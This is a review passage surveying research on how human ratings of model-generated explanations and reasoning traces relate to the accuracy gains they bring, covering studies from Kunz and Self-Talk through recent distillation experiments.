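On e-SNLI, every set of generated explanations lowered accuracy, from 89.8 percent to at most 86.6 percent. The ratings were much better than on ECQA. The raters found valid reasoning in 67.0 percent of the single-task explanations and 68.8 percent of the multi-task ones, and more than 80 percent of each set supported the label.

So the explanations with poor ratings raised accuracy on one dataset, and those with fairly good ratings lowered it on the other. The difference probably has more to do with the baselines than with the explanations. BERT alone was right about nine times in ten on e-SNLI, so GPT-2's explanations could correct few wrong answers but could change many right ones.

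The explanations can easily mislead a model because, as Kunz and colleagues note, they tend to follow a template for each label. For example, "Not all fires are large" signals "neutral", and a statement that someone cannot do two things at the same time signals "contradiction". If the generating model uses the wrong template, its explanation signals the wrong label, even though the sentence is sensible. If it uses the right template less often than BERT would predict the right label alone, relying on its explanations makes BERT less accurate.

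### Whether false statements can help

Kunz and colleagues suggest that the multi-task explanations did so well on ECQA because they add new information, which can give the classifier useful context even when it is false. They think the single-task model, in contrast, produces safe, template-like sentences that add nothing to the question.

In their example, the question is how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts that he knew were fake. The choice being considered, "painful memories", is wrong. The single-task model generated "Painful memories is not a feeling." The multi-task model generated "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." This explanation is nonsense, but it contains "fear" and "embarrassed", which are both feelings and might help the classifier detect that a better answer exists.

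Some of the results fit this idea. The multi-task explanations contained new information more often, and 63.7 percent of the explanations that raters flagged as containing new information were factually wrong. Kunz and colleagues also trained BERT on generated explanations without any human ones. The lower-rated multi-task explanations were more useful in this test, with BERT reaching 46.9 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for the single-task ones.

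Other results fit it badly. Raters found new information in 21.1 percent of the multi-task explanations and 12.6 percent of the single-task ones, a small difference to account for the whole effect. Explanations can also help without adding new information. Human explanations on e-SNLI rarely contain any (5.2 percent), but they raised accuracy from 89.8 to 99.3 percent.

Safe text can also be useful to a classifier. For a question about why Sam couldn't sleep, the single-task model wrote, "Bed is not a correct option." A human reader learns nothing from this, but the sentence shows which option the model rejected, which can help a classifier if the model's judgments are right more often than chance. The description of the single-task model as template-like is open to doubt, because it used 7,946 different words, compared with 4,436 for the multi-task model. However, copying words from varied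 questions into a template could also produce a large vocabulary.

A rival explanation is that the multi-task model was better at identifying the correct choice, since it had trained to predict labels, and that this affected its wording in ways BERT could detect. Kunz and colleagues didn't test this. One way to separate the two ideas would be to check whether the explanations that raters marked as new but false raised BERT's score for the correct label. The researchers leave that check to future work, so the hypothesis remains a reasonable guess.

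Kunz and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. GPT-2 and BERT were already behind the state of the art in 2022, and larger models could lead to different conclusions. Ratings were low overall, and raters found valid reasoning in only 49 percent of the human explanations on ECQA. The multi-task model's prediction errors may also have affected its explanations. If it wrongly predicted that a choice was correct, its explanation may have supported that choice, and raters would have marked the explanation down for the wrong answer. Kunz and colleagues propose generating several explanations per question and keeping one that accompanies a correct prediction. The study also compares only two sources of explanations on each dataset, so it can show that a large gap in ratings can exist without a gap in accuracy, but it can't estimate how often this happens.

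### Clarifications that rescued a wrong answer

A study of single sentences comes closer to testing whether text that people find useless can help a model. In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) had language models look for background knowledge by writing questions and answering them. The model completed a fixed opening such as "What is the definition of" to form a question, then wrote short answers, which the researchers call clarifications.

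A second model, or the same one, used the clarifications to choose an answer without any training on the task. For each answer choice $a$, it computed

$$\text{score}(a) = \min_{c}\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $t_1 \ldots t_n$ is the text formed by the question, the choice and a clarification $c$, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each successive word or word piece. The sum measures how surprising the text is. The model therefore picked the choice that could be made to sound most natural by the best available clarification.

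Shwartz and colleagues then collected clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and showed each to three crowdworkers. The workers judged about 60 percent of these clarifications to be factually correct, but only 40 percent on average to add helpful information. The average covers clarifications from knowledge bases such as ConceptNet as well as from language models. When the researchers broke the helpfulness figures down by task and source, most were below 40 percent.

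Because of how the researchers chose the sample, the result doesn't establish that models benefit from knowledge that people can't recognize as useful. Any added text changes the scores, and some changes will favour the right choice by chance. If meaningless clarifications made the model pick at random among five choices, they would still correct a fifth of the wrong answers they affected, and raters would be right to call all of them unhelpful.

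Random corrections of this kind come with random mistakes, so the effect on all questions is a better test. On CommonsenseQA, the best self-talk system scored 26.9 percent on the test set, compared with 34.0 percent for the best model without clarifications. The clarifications did more harm than good there, even though some of them rescued individual answers. The figures for clarifications written by GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, show how little the ratings of the successes reveal about the overall effect:

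| Task | Successful clarifications that raters found helpful (%) | Change in accuracy over all questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out which of two people or things a sentence means) | 24 | +0.08 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 26 | +3.96 |
| MC-TACO (timing and order of events) | 42 | +2.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50 | −3.65 |

The changes in accuracy are averages over several answer-scoring models. Raters were most positive about the successful clarifications on CommonsenseQA, the only one of the four tasks where accuracy fell. Both results are possible because the raters never saw the clarifications that caused new mistakes. The researchers sorted a sample of those by type of error, and most were irrelevant, nonsensical, or relevant but not enough to reach the answer. If the crowdworkers had judged both kinds without knowing which was which, their ratings could have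 shown whether clarifications that looked helpful were more likely to correct an answer than to cause a mistake.

Shwartz and colleagues suggest that unhelpful clarifications can still correct a model's answer by supplying lexical cues, which are words that make an answer choice more probable without giving a reason for it. For example, the right answer to a question about what professors primarily do is "teach courses". The model switched to this answer when given the clarification that professors are mainly there "to teach students how they can improve their knowledge". A person learns almost nothing from this clarification, but it contains "teach", and language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared.

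This explanation is quite convincing because the score measures only how natural the text is. It can also account for the losses. Most of the wrong choices in CommonsenseQA are related to the same concept as the right one, so a clarification on the topic can easily contain words that favour a wrong choice. When the question asked what people usually feel when falling in love, one source supplied "Suffering from unrequited love", which favours "suffering" over the correct "happiness".

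Raters may also have dismissed some knowledge because they already had it. The researchers looked at a sample of clarifications that raters had judged relevant but unhelpful, and thought that 10 percent did contain some helpful knowledge, which the raters had probably found too trivial. A small model might not have had that knowledge.

### Cases where ratings and accuracy point the same way

Sun and colleagues also compared human explanations with generated ones, and the human ones did better on both of their measures. They trained one T5-base model to write explanations in the style of CoS-E and another in the style of ECQA. Crowdworkers, who could see the correct answer, then compared a human and a generated explanation for each of 120 questions. For ECQA, the crowdworkers found background knowledge only in the human explanation 43 percent of the time, only in the generated one 23 percent,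 in both 19 percent and in neither 15 percent. The human explanations also did better for CoS-E, by a smaller margin.

A downstream T5-base model performed far better with the human explanations than with the generated ones. It answered 96.6 percent of questions correctly when trained and tested with ECQA's human explanations, and 44.6 percent when trained and tested with generated explanations in the same style. For CoS-E, the figures were 78.5 and 43.9 percent.

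Much of that gap probably comes from leakage, because the human annotators knew the answers and the generating model had to guess. The human ratings and model accuracy also agree only on the ranking. Raters found background knowledge in about 42 percent of the generated ECQA explanations, but a model that used them was 12 points less accurate than one that had never seen an explanation, which scored 57.0 percent.

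Sun and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations introduced too much noise. Another plausible cause is a difference between the explanations used in training and testing. The model that generated them had learned from the human explanations for the training questions, and then wrote new ones for those same questions. These would tend to contain the right answer more often than its explanations for unseen questions, so the downstream model would learn to rely on them too much. The downstream model did learn to use explanations, since the version trained on generated ECQA explanations reached 93.4 percent when it received human ones at test time.

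The same study contains a more detailed comparison. Sun and colleagues had sorted the CoS-E explanations by whether they add background knowledge and whether they leak the answer. They also report the accuracy for each group, using a model trained with all the CoS-E explanations:

| Adds background knowledge | Leaks the answer | Number of explanations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82 | 97.6 |
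| No | Yes | 547 | 96.3 |
| Yes | No | 59 | 71.2 |
| No | No | 533 | 58.0 |

Background knowledge in an explanation is associated with accuracy 13 points higher when the explanation doesn't leak the answer, but makes almost no difference when it does. Careful human judgements of content can therefore predict how much an explanation helps a model, but leakage can hide the relationship. The evidence for the 13-point difference is thin because it comes from only 59 explanations, which belong to different questions that may have varied in difficulty.

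Sun and colleagues also describe a 47 percent gain from informative explanations that don't leak, based on a rise in accuracy from 40.7 to 59.9 percent when 5 percent of training questions came with an explanation. This overstates the benefit because the lower figure is for a model that had never trained with explanations, and receiving them in the test made it less accurate. On the full set of questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 57.0 percent without explanations to 46.1 percent with them.

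In *ArT*, Wang and Zhao (2021) aimed to improve on Self-Talk and found that ratings agreed with accuracy. Their system picks out key phrases in the question and has GPT-2 complete openings about them, such as "The main function of [phrase] is". For each of two datasets, two annotators scored 100 randomly chosen pieces of generated knowledge from −1 (harmful) to 1 (useful). Random sampling avoids the selection problem in the Self-Talk ratings.

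On COPA, a test about causes and effects, the average usefulness was 0.28 for ArT and 0.20 for Self-Talk. On SocialIQA, a test about social situations, it was 0.27 for ArT and 0.16 for Self-Talk. ArT was also usually slightly more accurate. With GPT-2 XL, ArT scored 67.6 percent on COPA to Self-Talk's 66.2, and 47.3 percent on SocialIQA to Self-Talk's 47.2. With the medium-sized GPT-2, Self-Talk was slightly ahead on COPA.

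ArT averages over 32 pieces of knowledge, while Self-Talk uses only the piece that most favours each choice. Some of ArT's advantage may come from the averaging, which would dilute the effect of one misleading sentence. Wang and Zhao also add a step for COPA that reasons backwards from effect to cause. This step raises the score to 69.8 percent, but the gain does not come from the quality of the generated text.

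### The same rationales, used well or badly

The way a model is trained to use a rationale can matter as much as the rationale's content. In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, wrote a rationale for every answer choice. A much smaller T5-base model then read these and scored the choices. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the rationale or replaced 30 percent of its words at random, and taught the small model to be less confident in those cases. They wanted it to rely on the rationale instead of on shortcuts in the question.

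On CommonsenseQA, T5-base scored 58.7 percent without rationales, 59.5 percent with rationales and ordinary training, and 61.7 percent with rationales and PINTO's training. For a question about where to put leftover cake, the rationale for "refrigerator" was that it is used to store food, and the rationale for "oven" was that it is used to bake cakes. T5-base chose the oven after ordinary training and the refrigerator after PINTO's training. The rationales were the same both times, so a rating of them couldn't have predicted both results.

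Wang and colleagues collected ratings for 100 generated rationales and the human-written ones. On a scale where 1 is best, the generated rationales scored close to the human-written ones on factual accuracy (0.91 against 0.94), new information (0.69 against 0.71) and support for the answer (0.87 against 0.90). They were clearly behind only on whether they gave enough information to justify the answer (0.65 against 0.82). The trained models were also generally more accurate with human-written rationales than with generated ones. That matches that last gap in the ratings, but the human rationales came from ECQA, whose writers knew the answers, so leakage of the answers could account for some or all of the gain.

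The researchers also compared rationales from models of different sizes. With PINTO's training, accuracy was 61.1 percent using rationales from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 61.3 percent using rationales from GPT-3 (175 billion). People would very likely rate GPT-3's rationales higher. If so, this would be another case where better ratings bring almost no gain in accuracy, but Wang and colleagues didn't collect separate ratings for each model's rationales.

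### Studies with newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure both human ratings of rationales and a model's accuracy when given the same rationales are hard to find. Neither of the two closest examples has human ratings for all the rationales it tests.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on rationales written by GPT-3.5. They kept only rationales that led to correct answers, and a brief examination confirmed the quality of the data. Compared with training on answers alone, training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on four sets of mathematics problems. No people rated these rationales, so the study shows only that a model's approval can fail to predict whether rationales will help. It also suggests that the effect of approved rationales depends heavily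 on the task.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Do not smoke". They trained smaller models on rationales that large models had written for the correct label. Three annotators scored 240 of the rationales from 1 to 5 for whether the image supported the claims and whether the reasoning was coherent. The researchers used these scores to check how well GPT-5 judged rationales. Of the rationales that GPT-5 scored 4 or higher, 98.5 percent also averaged 4 or higher from the annotators.

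Lee and colleagues then improved the training set. Automatic checks flagged 22.6 percent of the rationales as possibly ungrounded in the image or inconsistent with the label. GPT-5 scored these and rewrote any below 4 until they passed, and people verified the corrections. The researchers trained four small models on the original rationales and on the improved set. The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images, for training on the full mix of rationale types:

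| Model | Original rationales (%) | Improved rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68.6 | 67.0 |

Two models improved and two got worse. The results look somewhat better in the researchers' other experiments, which used narrower mixes of rationale types. With those included, accuracy rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, including all five for Phi. Small changes in either direction are hard to interpret because most of the rationales were the same in both training sets and the amount of training text differed slightly.

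One rewritten rationale suggests how a correction could harm a model trained on it. The image shows a person in despair in a very messy room, the message is "Clean your home's windows", and the correct label is "unpersuasive". The original rationale focused on the person's distress and the clutter. The revised one describes the scene more fully, including large dirty windows and cleaning supplies, before reaching the same conclusion. A person checking it against the image would find it more accurate. But a small model trained on it would be given dirty windows and cleaning supplies alongside the label "unpersuasive", although these details could equally support the opposite label. The trained models did become worse at recognizing unpersuasive images after the revisions, which fits this explanation, but Lee and colleagues caution that the example and the drop don't establish causation.

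## Experiments that compare a model's accuracy with and without a rationale

A rationale can score highly for quality and still not improve its reader's answers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A standard machine-learning model made forecasts for 60 weeks, and SHAP values measured how much each input had raised or lowered each forecast. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then each turned those values into a short explanation.

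The same two language models made all 2,730 judgements, standing in for readers without expertise, and no people took part. The 2026 study relied on quality scores from the group's earlier study with the same set-up. Those scores also came from a language model, which was prompted to grade the text using a method called G-Eval. The two writers averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5.

The judges always saw the forecast and the data behind it. These are the shares they got right with and without explanations:

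| Task | Without explanations (%) | With explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task in the placebo experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Accept a forecast based on sound data | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Flag a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0 | 15.0 |

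The differences in the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the margins of error are wide enough that a modest benefit is also possible. The first two rows describe nominally the same task with the same information, yet accuracy with explanations differs by almost 9 points between them.

In the placebo experiment, some judges received an explanation written for a different week. Their accuracy was 45.8 percent, about the same as with the right explanation or none. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is weak, since both increases are small and the one with the placebo narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .051).

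The harm in the last row is clearer. The researchers falsified the recent consumption figures so that consumption looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, then generated new forecasts and explanations from them. The explanations described the false figures as if they made sense, and the judges flagged half as many of these forecasts with the explanations as without them. They also wrongly flagged fewer sound forecasts (1.7 percent, down from 5.0), so the explanations seem to have made them more willing to accept any forecast.

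### Large gains on mathematics, small ones elsewhere

Rationales often improve accuracy, but the effect depends on the task and the model. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt. On e-SNLI, an early version of InstructGPT scored 56.8 percent without explanations, 41.8 percent when it explained before answering, and 59.4 percent when it explained after answering. A newer model, text-davinci-002, was more accurate on all three datasets in the study when it explained first than when it gave no explanation. On invented puzzles about who knows whom, its accuracy rose from 72.0 to 86.9 percent.

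*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiles 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of models' scores with and without chain-of-thought (CoT), which is reasoning written out before the answer. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 41.6 points on MATH, which contains competition problems, and 66.9 on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, up to 95 percent of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

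Most of the benefit of writing a rationale comes from carrying out a calculation rather than planning it. A model that works out 23 × 47 by writing 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161 then only has to add the two results. To answer directly, it would have to do the whole multiplication at once. Questions about everyday knowledge rarely have such intermediate results. CommonsenseQA, the source of much of the evidence on ratings, is one of the datasets where reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, so people have mostly rated rationales for questions where writing one does little to help the model.

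### A wrong early step

Reasoning can lower accuracy when a model makes a mistake and bases its answer on it. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns each input into an output. The model sees several examples and must work out the output for a new input. Models were right roughly 30 percent of the time when they answered directly and 25 percent when they reasoned step by step first, a difference of 5.1 points.

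A model that writes out its reasoning about such a puzzle usually starts by stating the rule, and a wrong rule can make the rest of the reasoning wrong. The researchers tested this first step separately on two of the datasets and found that models were worse at finding the rule than at applying the correct one.

Models don't always follow the rule they state. On MiniSCAN, a task in which models translate an invented language, they answered correctly 16.65 percent of the time when they reasoned first. They found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32 percent of cases, so many right answers must have followed a faulty rationale. Zheng and colleagues infer that a model also picks up the pattern directly from the examples, without putting it into words, and that this sometimes leads it to the right answer despite a faulty rationale. A rater would be correct to mark those rationales down,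 even though the answers were right.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. These models are trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. The researchers began each trace with unhelpful text, such as a wrong solution or reasoning about another question, and let the model continue. Every type of unhelpful text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92 percent of its original level.

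Larger models could recognize irrelevant text almost perfectly when asked, but they still tended to continue from it. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped, but accuracy recovered to at most about half its normal level, which was measured with the model's own reasoning rather than with a direct answer. The wrong solutions came from a much weaker model, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from a model's own early mistakes.

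A model can also reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each line and forced the model to answer at that point. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, MM-Eureka's score rose from 38.6 percent with no reasoning to 48.2 percent with its full reasoning. On another 11.3 percent of the problems, the model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

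Stopping every trace at its first correct answer would have raised the score to 59.5 percent. That figure overstates what better stopping could achieve, because stopping there requires knowing the answer and counts lucky guesses as correct. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24 percent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 percent), where lucky guesses are easier. Their argument is reasonable, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

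### Arguing for an answer already chosen

In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) told one model the correct answer to a question and had it explain why that answer was right. In another condition, the model had to describe when the answer might not hold. A second model then received the explanation as a hint. The study used three small models (versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek) in both roles, on 800 examples from each of four datasets.

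The table gives accuracy averaged over the three reading models. The ranges cover the three models that wrote the explanations.

| Dataset | No explanation (%) | Human explanation (%) | Model argues for the correct answer (%) | Model argues against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 50 | 61 | 64–95 | 42–60 |
| StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) | 57 | 64 | 65–85 | 49–54 |
| e-CARE (cause and effect) | 50 | 59 | 68–89 | 51–61 |
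| e-RTE-3-it (entailment in Italian) | 47 | 50 | 58–67 | 20–34 |

Arguments against the correct answer lowered accuracy on StrategyQA and the Italian dataset, whichever model wrote them. On e-SNLI, arguments from Llama and Gemma lowered accuracy, but those from DeepSeek raised it. The researchers read some of the contrary explanations that had led to correct answers. In some cases, the model that wrote them had refused to argue for the wrong answer. Other explanations began with ordinary reasoning at length and hit the length limit before arguing for the wrong answer. The models that read the explanations mostly gave the answer that the explanation supported, much as BERT did when GPT-2's explanations misled it in the study by Kunz and colleagues.

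Zaninello and colleagues define an explanation's quality as the accuracy it produces. By that measure, the models' explanations for the correct answer beat the human ones on every dataset. However, the writers of these explanations knew the answer and could give it away. The researchers replaced words such as "contradiction" with a placeholder, but the remaining text can still reveal the label, as "A child is not necessarily a daughter" does for "neutral". The scores therefore reflect both useful information and leaked answers. The definition also treats quality and benefit as the same thing, so these scores can't show a mismatch between them.

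A model that reasons and answers by itself can also argue backwards from an answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people know and believe, and reports that the models often looked at the answer options first and then searched for a justification for one of them. Having the models finish their reasoning before matching it to an option made them better at resisting the wrong options.

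### Length without information

A rationale that only restates the question can lower a model's accuracy by adding text. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of length alone by having models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. The filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer.

Their explanation is that filler separates the examples in the prompt from the answer that depends on them. To check this, they moved the models' real rationales in front of the examples. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. On two of the datasets, models did better after producing filler than after reasoning about the puzzle, so the content of those rationales, and not only their length, must have lowered accuracy.

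A sonnet differs from a restatement, and the harm may be specific to tasks that depend on a series of examples. Yang and colleagues also planted rambling text that is closer to an empty rationale, with phrases such as "let me break this down step by step". It also lowered accuracy, but less than a wrong solution did. In the energy study, explanations that mostly paraphrased the data had no clear effect on most tasks.

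### Judgements that are hard to put into words

Giving a verbal account can worsen performance on some tasks, even when the account contains no obvious mistake. Psychologists have found, for example, that people recognize a face less well after describing it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. They expected deliberation to hurt the models too on three of the tasks.

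The first was learning an artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 percent when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50 percent. Seven of the eight models tested both ways scored lower when they reasoned first, most by less than 10 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose slightly, from 65.9 percent to 67.7 percent.

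The study's most quoted figure is a 36.3-point drop in accuracy, from 94.0 percent for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7 percent for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These are two different models, so the drop can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

In the face test, the model had to find the same person among five pictures. All five people matched on seven describable features, including age group, eye colour and hair length, so a description in words could hardly tell them apart. All six models scored lower when they reasoned first, although one model's drop could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent.

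The remaining task shows most clearly how reasoning in words can mislead a model. The model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the category 80 percent of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so remembering the category for each colour would give a perfect score. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by using only the 80 percent feature.

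In the published version of the study, from 2025, Liu and colleagues describe the effects of reasoning on the other three tasks as mixed. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of sentences but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2 to 68.2 percent. It made no clear difference when models judged how far a glass can tilt before it spills. It usually helped models choose between apartments with 80 listed features each, perhaps because a model can reread a long list that a person would forget.

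### Newer reasoning models

Many recent models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the two conditions are easy to compare. Models are usually more accurate overall with a trace. On law school admission questions in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5 to 98.8 percent. GPT-5 answered 38 questions correctly only with reasoning and 3 only without it. For Claude Opus 4, those counts were 33 and 7, and its improvement came entirely from the logic questions, with essentially none in reading comprehension. Gains can be much larger on harder material. In *WearableQA* (2026), which asks about health data from wearable devices, reasoning added up to 27 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but an average of only 2 to 3 for open-weight models.

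Reasoning still lowers scores on some simpler tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. Qwen3.6-27B, given one example, scored 89.9 percent without reasoning and did worse with it. Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without reasoning on the four tasks it could already do almost perfectly. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports an average F1 of 91.5 without reasoning and 86.7 with it for judging whether film reviews are positive. Those averages include both models that can switch reasoning off and pairs of separately trained models, so training differences may account for part of the gap.

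A small overall gain can hide losses on particular kinds of questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car to an agency across the street. Reasoning added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude lost 20.0 on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Tang suggests that reasoning led the models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

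Little can be concluded from the figures for single categories, because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which allows only three runs per question. With three runs, the 26.7-point loss amounts to four answers out of 15.

The effect of reasoning on newer models' performance varies across visual tasks. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning brought little benefit or did some harm on visual perception tasks. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), however, GPT-5's average score on a mental imagery test rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 3.35 with the most. None of these newer studies repeats the grammar, face or vehicle experiments, so it's unclear whether reasoning would still lower the best current models' accuracy on them.

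### Where human judgements are available

Almost all of these experiments measured accuracy without asking people to rate the rationales. They show that a rationale can lower accuracy, but not that people would have approved of it. Raters might well have rejected a rationale that stated a wrong rule or argued for the wrong side.

Ye and Durrett are an exception because they checked some of the explanations by hand. For one set, InstructGPT wrote an explanation before answering each of 250 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers judged whether each explanation was true to the paragraphs and whether it supported the model's answer.

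The model answered 62.0 percent of the questions correctly. Of its explanations, 79.6 percent were true to the text and 91.2 percent supported the answer. Being true to the text was the better predictor of a correct answer. Explanations were either true to the text with a correct answer, or untrue with an incorrect one, in 80.0 percent of cases, compared with about 57 percent expected by chance. The same comparison for explanations that supported the answer gave a match in 68.4 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected by chance.

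These figures imply that about 80 percent of the wrong answers came with an explanation that supported them, and about half came with one that was true to the text. Checking whether the explanation supports the answer, a standard question in rating studies, would therefore have missed most of the errors. Checking the explanation against the text would have caught about half. Neither check can establish that a sound explanation caused a right answer, because both may result from an easier question.

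## Experiments that train models on readable and unreadable reasoning

Small models often learn to reason by imitating larger ones, a process called distillation. A larger model, the teacher, writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each training question. Researchers usually discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the rest. For a question $x$, a trace with the tokens $r_1 \ldots r_n$ and an answer $y$, fine-tuning adjusts the student to reduce

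$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(r_t \mid x, r_1 \ldots r_{t-1}) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, r_1 \ldots r_n)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the trace and then to the answer. In the test, the student receives only a new question and has to write its own trace before answering.

The formula does not depend on whether a person could follow the trace. It also weights every token equally, so a 300-word trace influences the student far more than a three-word answer. The student can learn the teacher's habits, such as checking every option in turn, even if readers find them tedious.

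### Raw traces, summaries and tidy traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, collected ratings and accuracies for four kinds of trace. They used CoTemp QA, a dataset in which each question comes with a list of dated facts about a person. One question asks who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked for TDC, from September 2004 to February 2006. The answer is Tryg and Alka, where the list has her working from 2002 to 2011. The four kinds of trace were:

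- Raw traces from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. For this question, R1 goes through all nine other employers, compares the dates, and then hesitates because the question seems to ask for only one.
- Summaries of R1's traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini.
- Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer.
- Algorithmic traces, which a program assembled from the dataset. The one for this question states that the relation between the events is "during" and quotes the facts about Tryg and Alka.

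The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,798 questions and tested them on 950 others. Every model except Qwen3-8B was most accurate when trained on raw traces. Algorithmic traces led to lower accuracy than summaries and explanations.

The accuracies for raw traces appear only as bars in a chart. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports accuracies for the algorithmic traces: 39.6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, 52.9 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 82.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. All three models were more accurate with raw traces, and the gain was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

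People rated the traces in nearly the opposite order. Separate groups of 25 people each saw one kind of trace and the model's answers for the same five questions. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5 and, at the end, how demanding and frustrating the task had been.

| Statement or question | Raw | Summary | Explanation | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
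| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.48, so they are probably averages. The number of participants is also unclear, because the abstract gives 100, which matches four groups of 25, while the introduction mentions five groups and 125 people. Raw traces scored significantly lower than each of the other kinds on every aspect of interpretability. Oddly, the large difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries was not significant (p = .055). The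 study also used only five questions, so one or two especially rambling traces could have lowered the scores for raw traces.

Raters found fewer gaps in the algorithmic traces than in the raw ones, even though algorithmic traces omit the comparison of dates and raw traces include it for every employer. The raters already had the answer and could quickly check the quoted fact. A student model that still has to find the answer may need the comparison.

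### What else differed between the traces

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose training traces for accuracy alone and write separate explanations for people. Their results show that the best-rated kind of trace can be the worst for training. But the four kinds of trace differ in several ways besides readability, so the results don't show that a trace trains better because it is hard to read.

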